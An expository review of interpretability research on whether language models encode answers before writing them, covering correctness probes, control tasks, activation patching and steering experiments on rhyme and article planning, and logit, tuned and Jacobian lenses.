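Many probes predict only whether the coming answer is correct, which requires less than predicting the answer itself. They are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that always predicts "correct" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

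Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such probes at different points in a reply. On trivia questions, they found these AUROCs:

| Source of the prediction | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the last token of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
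| The model's lowest score for any token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A probe that reads only the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly about as well as the model's own scores for an answer it has already written. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal at the end of the question in three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes, trained on general trivia, also worked on other factual question sets, and predicted correct answers better than the confidence the models stated in words.

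Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between unrelated tasks, the probes rarely did better than the model's token scores, so there is probably no single signal for truth. A probe's success at the end of a question also doesn't show that the model has an answer at that point, because the activations may only encode that the question is obscure.

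Activations may also encode how settled the answer is. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each question and trained probes on a reply generated with greedy decoding. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but 0.61 to 0.68 for questions where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. The second was often more than 90% accurate, so the activations encoded the model's wrong choices too. If the model replies with a letter straight away, the second result is unsurprising, because the letter is the next token.

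### Recognising an answer the model does not write

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge as cases where a model's activations rank answers better than its outputs do. For each question, the score K is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranks higher. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

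| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

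Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions and 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe had a higher K than any method based on the model's outputs, by 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama 3 8B and 40% on average across three models. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong.

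Both probes, however, read the activations *after* the model had processed a candidate answer. They show that the model's state differs after reading "Volvo Buses" and after reading "BMW", but not that it had encoded "Volvo Buses" when it reached the question mark. The effect is closer to a recognition test, in which someone who can't recall a name picks it from a list, than to the tip-of-the-tongue state to which Gekhman and colleagues compare it.

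### Controls for what the probe learns

A probe is also a trained model, and it may do some of the work that researchers credit to the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. It proposes testing each probe on a control task with random labels, which the probe can learn only by memorising. In the story example, one could assign an animal at random to each character's name, so that every story about Mia counts as "owl". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

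selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 80% of the real animals right and 70% of the randomly assigned ones, its selectivity is only 10 points, and the 80% mostly reflects how easily the probe memorises. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than larger probes with similar accuracy.

A control has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a piece of written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe can still benefit from detecting position. The real probes'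 AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control with random labels doesn't rule out a probe relying on cues in the prompt. Stories that open with a walk in the park may often lead to a bird, so a probe could predict the bird by detecting "walk" and "park", which the activations certainly encode. Dong and colleagues describe a related shortcut. If a model answers yes/no questions in the language of the prompt, a probe can distinguish "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" by detecting French. They had models explain before choosing, and dropped stories with an animal in the first two words, so that the next token would not reveal the answer. They compared their probes with random guessing, but a fairer comparison would include a classifier that predicts the answer from the prompt.

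Even that comparison has a limit, because a reader of the text who had a copy of the model could recompute the activations. Researchers can still test how easy the information is to extract. If a simple probe predicts the answer better than a capable reader of the same text, the network has probably already done some of the computation needed to reach it.

### Forecasts from the first 48 tokens

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison for Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model is called looped because it runs the same stack of 48 layers four times for each token. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from some facts and rules.

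Earlier versions of the study used activations from just before the line "FINAL ANSWER". An audit showed that 56% of the replies had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been evaluating an answer already written instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only replies in which a detector found no stated answer by then. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer was right.

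| Basis of the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| The text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.552 |
| The text, read by a classifier based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and number of steps in the proof | 0.686 |
| The activations, read by a linear probe | 0.758 |
| The text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

The probe did far better than token confidence, but no better than DeBERTa, a language model trained here as a classifier. When Kirin labelled replies by the first final answer they gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. Much of the probe's signal also seems to reflect how difficult the question is. On 1,164 new questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question together reached an AUROC of 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the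 activations to these features raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Kirin compared right and wrong replies to the same question to hold difficulty constant. The activations for the two replies were identical at the end of the prompt, so no probe could have told them apart there. After 48 tokens, the probe scored the right reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The word-frequency classifier did so in 75%, so the difference was also visible in the text. In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored the right reply higher in 76% of those where the wrong reply would state its answer first, and in 52% of the rest, which is no better than chance. It may have been detecting that the model was rushing to a conclusion. The same comparison was inconclusive on school maths problems and on a sister model.

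Kirin also tried to improve the model's answers by shifting its activations along directions taken from probes, but none of these attempts worked. This would be expected if the probes detect a symptom of an upcoming error rather than its cause, though a different kind of change might have had an effect.

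## Interventions: changing the internal state and observing the answer

Researchers test whether a model uses an answer that a probe detects by changing the model's activations as it runs, keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the reply changes as predicted. Hanna and Ameisen did this with the story task that had led Dong and colleagues to conclude that models plan their replies. They first confirmed that a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four animals Llama 3 8B (2024) would introduce. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then paired each story with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, in every layer.

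If those activations decided the animal, the first story should have introduced the second story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, including Qwen3 models from 2025 with up to 14 billion parameters. In more than 70% of cases, the animal stayed the same. However, the rest of the story was still in the context, so the original animal could be recomputed from it at later positions. The result shows only that the state the probe read had little effect on which animal appeared. The task also created little need to pick an animal early, since many animals could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox darted into the garage".

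### Patching, steering and suppression

Overwriting activations with those from another run, as in this experiment, is called *activation patching*. Suppression weakens or removes something already in the activations, which tests whether the model needs a state it formed by itself. Patching and steering test what the model would do in a different state. A model might respond strongly to an added vector for "Paris" even if it never forms that state on its own.

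Activations mix many properties, so researchers need a way to change one at a time. Several of the studies below use a second network, a *transcoder*, which imitates the small neural network in each layer. The transcoder turns that network's input h into a long list of numbers z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), almost all of them zero, and predicts the output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each number in z is a *feature*, which ideally responds to a single concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. To intervene, researchers replace z with an altered list z′ and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the layer's real output. They can remove a feature by setting it to zero or amplify it by, for example, multiplying its value by five.

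### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead the model to name a capital, it wrote something that wasn't a capital.

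They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model wrote "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". It had evidently been using an intermediate result, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply, although it also used a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The answer was the very next token, so the experiment shows several steps of reasoning within one forward pass but not whether a model can hold an answer while it writes other words.

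### "Rabbit" at the line break

A rhyming couplet is a better test of that, because the first line restricts the last word of the second. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and with greedy decoding it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written anything.

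Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that token produced a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a feature for "green", which the researchers had found in another poem, made the model end its line with "green". The same intervention had no effect at any other token. The words before the rhyme also changed. The "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like", so suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

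Lindsey and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 25 poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green" in each run, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. With "green" added, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

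The model encoded "rabbit" and used it, but had not clearly committed to it, because "habit" was also active and the model used that instead once "rabbit" was removed. The finding may not be typical. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder had no feature for some of the planned words. They also write that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights are private, so later studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

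### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested questions as well as rhymes in 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested nearly all of them both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They divide planning into two parts, much like Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word, or some property of it, at an earlier position. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

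They chose 20 nouns and paired each one that takes "an" with one of the same kind that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart", "elephant" with "whale" and "airport" with "hospital". Steering each of the ten pairs in both directions gave 20 tests. For every noun they had 13 questions that strongly suggested it, for computing a steering vector, and five more for testing. Two worked examples before each question showed the model the expected format, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". The vector for turning "eye" into "heart" was

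s = 1.5 × (mean activation for "heart" questions − mean activation for "eye" questions)

where both means come from the same layer and the same position. They added s to the residual stream at a single token: the last word of the question, the question mark or the newline after it. For each model and pair they kept the layer and position where steering worked best, which makes the effect look somewhat larger than a location fixed in advance would have done.

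In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made the model answer "heart" more often. It also made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often, and steering towards "eye" did the opposite. Information about the later word was therefore affecting the earlier one. But when a question strongly suggested the other noun, the noun being steered towards appeared much less often than it did in answer to questions that suggested it. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", especially in instruction-tuned models. Maar and colleagues suggest that a model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers, so changing one position or layer affects only part of the plan.

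This is the most direct evidence so far on what a model has ready when it finishes reading a question, but it covers only the two words "an eye". The vector also contains everything else that distinguishes questions about hearts from questions about eyes, including their topic. Adding the vector to a question about seeing might partly turn the question into one about pumping blood, which the model would then answer. The model would still be using the state at the end of the question, but that state need not contain the word "heart".

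A second difficulty is that the vector might change only the article, and the noun might then follow from the article. Maar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 80 questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before it wrote the number. When they steered questions whose answer was 3 towards 1, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of replies and "1" in 9.0%. For the question about the keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The vector must therefore have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

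The result depends on very few questions. There were ten test questions for each answer, so one question at 93% would alone produce an average of 9.3%. Steering in the other direction, from 1 to 3, produced "are" in 52.8% of replies but never changed the number to 3. In that case, the vector seems to have carried information about grammar but not about the answer.

### How far ahead the words prepare

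Researchers can use couplets to test whether a whole line leads up to its last word. Maar and colleagues computed steering vectors for ten families of rhymes in the same way as for nouns. In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" in place of "every trick".

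They measured backward planning with a *regeneration test*. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained, here "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme. In every model, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

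In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads do much of this work. (Each attention layer has several heads, which attend to earlier positions independently.) While the model writes the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline after it. Maar and colleagues recorded the output of the two heads in a steered run and patched it into an unsteered one. In the example about the house, the score of the steered continuation minus that of the original was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 with only the two heads patched. The two heads therefore reproduced

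(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In the four couplets they analysed, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. The same heads contributed little to answering questions, where a different head and the last layers mattered most, so the model doesn't have one general mechanism for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion about couplets. They tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the natural rhyme by −3 and those for another rhyme by 7, and the largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the earlier words in the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model finish each while steering it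 towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme equally often from either line, so the words written under steering had not made the rhyme more likely.

The difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could find the new rhyme without help from the second line, and slight preparation would hardly show. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test more sensitive, but a line passes even if preparation begins only a word or two before the end. Both studies contain signs that preparation often begins late. In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads usually influence the next word only towards the end of the line. In Qwen3, features that detect an approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Some features in the larger Qwen3 models promote a specific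 word in advance, but they mostly lead to short phrases such as "in the night".

These models usually prepare a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, had features for particular words, perhaps because it is a more capable model.

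### Which models plan

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning, and a clearer effect of size, in the choice between "a" and "an". They gave the models descriptions like the one that calls for "accountant", each after one completed example. All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less probable, and where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more probable. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they apparently had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

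Maar and colleagues, in contrast, write that planning is already present at one billion parameters. The two studies disagree partly because Maar and colleagues count a small model as planning if steering slightly shifts its choice of articles, whereas Hanna and Ameisen first check whether the model chooses the right article without steering. Both studies find more planning in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own replies may encourage it more. The largest model they used for these experiments is tiny by the standards of late 2026, and current models may plan considerably further ahead.

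*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* finds that a single small model, Gemma 2 2B, sometimes plans and sometimes does not. A set of features counts as planning for a later word if it points towards that word and if subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token and the tokens after it, and removes the planned word from the reply. If the features matter only immediately before the word, the model is *improvising*. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so the model had improvised a rhyme where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one.

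The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 that it solved, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* classifies 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and leaves the rest unclassified. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active as the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, without giving a rule.

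In another task, the model without instruction tuning had features for two incompatible continuations of a formula, "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign features led it to write the correct formula. Here again, a model was using a later token without being committed to it, since it also represented an alternative.

The criteria for planning are less strict than they seem. If an intervention changes the program for any reason, a particular later token will often disappear. The researchers excluded cases where steering produced nonsense, but a program can change and still be fluent. Making equally large changes to unrelated features would show how often a token disappears by accident.

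### Where the rhyme is

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the state that affected the rhyme was at the line break. Some open models encode the rhyme there too, but most don't seem to use it. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes on the newline could predict the coming rhyme in the largest models of three families, and that the rhyme became easier to predict as models got larger. The researchers then took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from the run on one line into the run on the other. The table gives the share of continuations that took on the other line's rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

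| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the encoding at the line break. Patching one layer at a time also showed how the information moved. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word changed the rhyme. After that, its effect dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

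The high numbers in the middle column are weak evidence of planning. In the early layers, the vector above "fright" contains little except the word itself, so replacing it with the vector for "fear" is much like editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. The same objection applies to much of Maar and colleagues' work on rhymes, since steering on the last word worked mainly in lower layers. A newline character has no sound, so the model must have added any rhyme information at that position. Maar and colleagues could steer effectively from the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

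*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that two small 2024 models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had a planning site like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. In one test, Gemma had to finish a verse whose last line began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for "around", at each position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for every position except the final token, where the intervention raised it to 0.46.

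A revised version from July 2026 corrects the interpretation. The intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, and the same intervention at the line break does nothing in these models. Jacopin now maintains only that the effect is confined to a single position, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no longer that the position is the same. Because the rhyme was the very next word, the intervention changed an ordinary next-token prediction, and improvisation would explain that just as well.

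Jacopin also tried six methods that didn't rely on suppressing one group of rhymes and adding another, including steering vectors and patching the whole residual stream. None produced the intended rhyme. The same kind of steering vector did change "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39%, in a test of factual recall. Jacopin concludes that the six methods can't detect rhyme planning in these models. But Jacopin added the failed steering vectors at the end of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with similar vectors at the end of the line to be rhymed. The methods may have failed because they were applied in the wrong place.

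### Whether the model normally uses the state

A successful intervention shows that a model *can* use a state. It is harder to establish that the model ordinarily does, because researchers often push activations far beyond their usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some of the interventions by Lindsey and colleagues multiply features by up to 15.

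Even patching, which uses values from real runs, can produce a state that no prompt would. Suppose the activations for some concept always lie within a distance of 1 of a central point. One natural state is at (1, 0) relative to the centre and another is at (0, 1). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (1, 1), at a distance of √2 (about 1.41), where no natural state lies. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model doesn't otherwise take. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network researchers have no independent way of knowing which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

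No single control settles this, but several rule out specific alternatives.

| Control | Alternative it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify random features | Any disturbance would help | No improvement in choosing "an" (Hanna and Ameisen) |
| Patch in zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence | Any replacement at the last word would change the rhyme | Almost never the target rhyme (*Where's the Plan?*) |
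| Amplify a feature but hold all other features fixed | The feature for "accountant" happens to raise the score of "an" directly | Effect much weaker (Hanna and Ameisen) |
| Write the earlier word into the prompt | The answer changes only because that word did | "is" never led to "1" (Maar and colleagues) |

Comparing an intervention with random changes can also show that it failed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small classifier that predicted from a model's activations how firmly the model favoured one action. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the real values, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from the length of the reasoning. But steering towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. The activations encoded the preference, but the intervention gave no evidence that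 the model used this encoding. It didn't rule out use either, because the researchers had no steering vector known to work on that model. In Jacopin's work, the experiment with Paris and Berlin showed that the method could work, so its failure on rhymes could be taken as informative.

These controls help show that an effect is specific. To test whether the model ordinarily relies on the state, researchers have to remove what is naturally there without adding anything artificial. Setting the "accountant" features to zero does this, so the drop in the probability of "an" is better evidence of reliance than the rise after multiplying them by five. The evidence is imperfect because zeroing random features sometimes did harm too.

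Another method leaves the state unchanged but prevents later positions from reading it. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to parts of the couplet. When they blocked both the last word of the first line and the line break, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and planned well, but its lines led up to the rhyme most reliably when both were available. The model therefore normally reads what it stores at the line break, although it can get most of the same information from the word before. The test covered only rhymes, but blocking attention to the question mark in "What is the capital of France?" would similarly show whether a model relies on an answer stored there or works it out again later.

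## Translating activations into words

To use a probe or a steering vector, researchers must decide in advance which answer to look for. Other methods turn an activation vector into a list of words or a description in sentences, so they can reveal an answer nobody thought to test for.

The simplest of these methods is the *logit lens*. A language model uses a fixed matrix to turn the top layer's vector into scores for the next token, called logits. The logit lens applies that matrix to a vector from a lower layer, skipping the layers in between. For example, a researcher could apply it at the question mark in "What is the capital of France?" and see whether "Paris" scores near the top. The method works fairly well in the upper layers, where the residual stream already resembles its final form. In lower layers, the model encodes concepts in different directions, so the scores are often meaningless.

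### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the vector there affects the top layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The average effect is

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the top layer's vector at position t′. The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. It gives the change in each number of the top vector per unit of change in each number of the lower one. E is the average over all pairs of positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any prompt:

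lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Multiplying the vector by J_ℓ estimates its contribution at the final layer. Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and W_U is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score. If J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

Averaging across texts is meant to find directions that favour a word in general. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "Paris" by 0.03 in a travel guide, by 0.03 in a history of France and not at all in a chemistry textbook. The average is 0.02, and no single text determines it. A high rank for "Paris" therefore means that vectors like this one tend to make the model write "Paris" now or later, not that it will do so in this text. In most layers, the Jacobian lens is even worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token.

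An older method, the *tuned lens*, is designed to forecast the model's final output. Researchers train a linear map for each layer to match that output, which makes the lens a kind of probe. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many the model has. From layer 38 upwards, the tuned lens gave "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", and the logit lens produced only fragments such as "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens skipped the intermediate step because it is trained to predict the result.

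The Jacobian lens assigns every token a direction in each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the vectors that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In that model, the lens's token lists make sense from about layer 38 to layer 92. In later layers, they mostly show the next token.

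### Steps on the way to an answer

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 writes "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for these words. Then c = V⁺h gives the amount of each word in the vector h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the edited vector is

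h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two amounts. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" becomes one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of it stays the same. After the swap, the model wrote "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 (both also from 2025).

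The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model derives "8" from "spider".

In another experiment, Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came only in the last layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 led to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 led to 70, which is 63 + 7.

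Some of these results did not replicate in an open model. Anthropic published invited comments from outside researchers as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated several experiments with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba. The findings on translation and misspelt words replicated, but those on arithmetic did not. On questions that need an intermediate fact, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" have related directions, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. The arithmetic experiments may have failed because Qwen is a weaker model or because of a mistake in the experiment.

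### Answers the model is not yet writing

In the examples so far, the answer was the next token. To test whether a model can hold something in its activations while writing other words, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic", then "nine" and, in higher layers, "seven". In the last layers, it listed the rest of "crookedly" instead. When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at the same point. When the prompt neither gave such an instruction nor mentioned the topic, the target words almost never appeared.

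A model can therefore compute an answer that its current output doesn't need, much as the small GPT-2 model worked on a product while it read padding zeros. The result of the sum came near the top of the list at some point in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, but only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept. Explicit instructions may not matter much, since just mentioning the target in the prompt had nearly the same effect. These results don't show what the model would do with the "seven" if someone later asked for it.

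A small experiment in the paper's appendix more closely resembles the guessing games. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of an item from some category and not to reveal it yet. The researchers noted which item the model eventually named, then checked whether that word had appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the request. The word was at or near the top of the lens's list in the finished chat model, but usually not in the base model, which was trained only to predict text.

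The chat model seems to encode its likely choice before its turn begins, but this doesn't show that it has committed to that choice. GPT-OSS 120B heavily favoured "planet" in Hangman and still failed most games, and a lens might well find such a favourite in its activations. Testing for commitment would require replaying the reveal and comparing the replies with the word in the lens. Seven prompts is also a very small sample, and the measure took the word's best rank across all positions in the user's message, which gives the word many chances to appear.

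### When the model uses the word and when it doesn't

The lens may show a word that is irrelevant to what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language in the text. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
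| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The lens listed the name of the language about equally often in every kind of task, so a probe would have found it in all of them, but the model used it in only some of them. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer when the task was to name the language or reason from it, and had little effect on the other tasks.

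A model can also use information that the lens doesn't list. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking line length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the activations had no effect. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the prompt. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". So even if "Paris" is missing from the lens at a question mark, the model may still encode it in another form.

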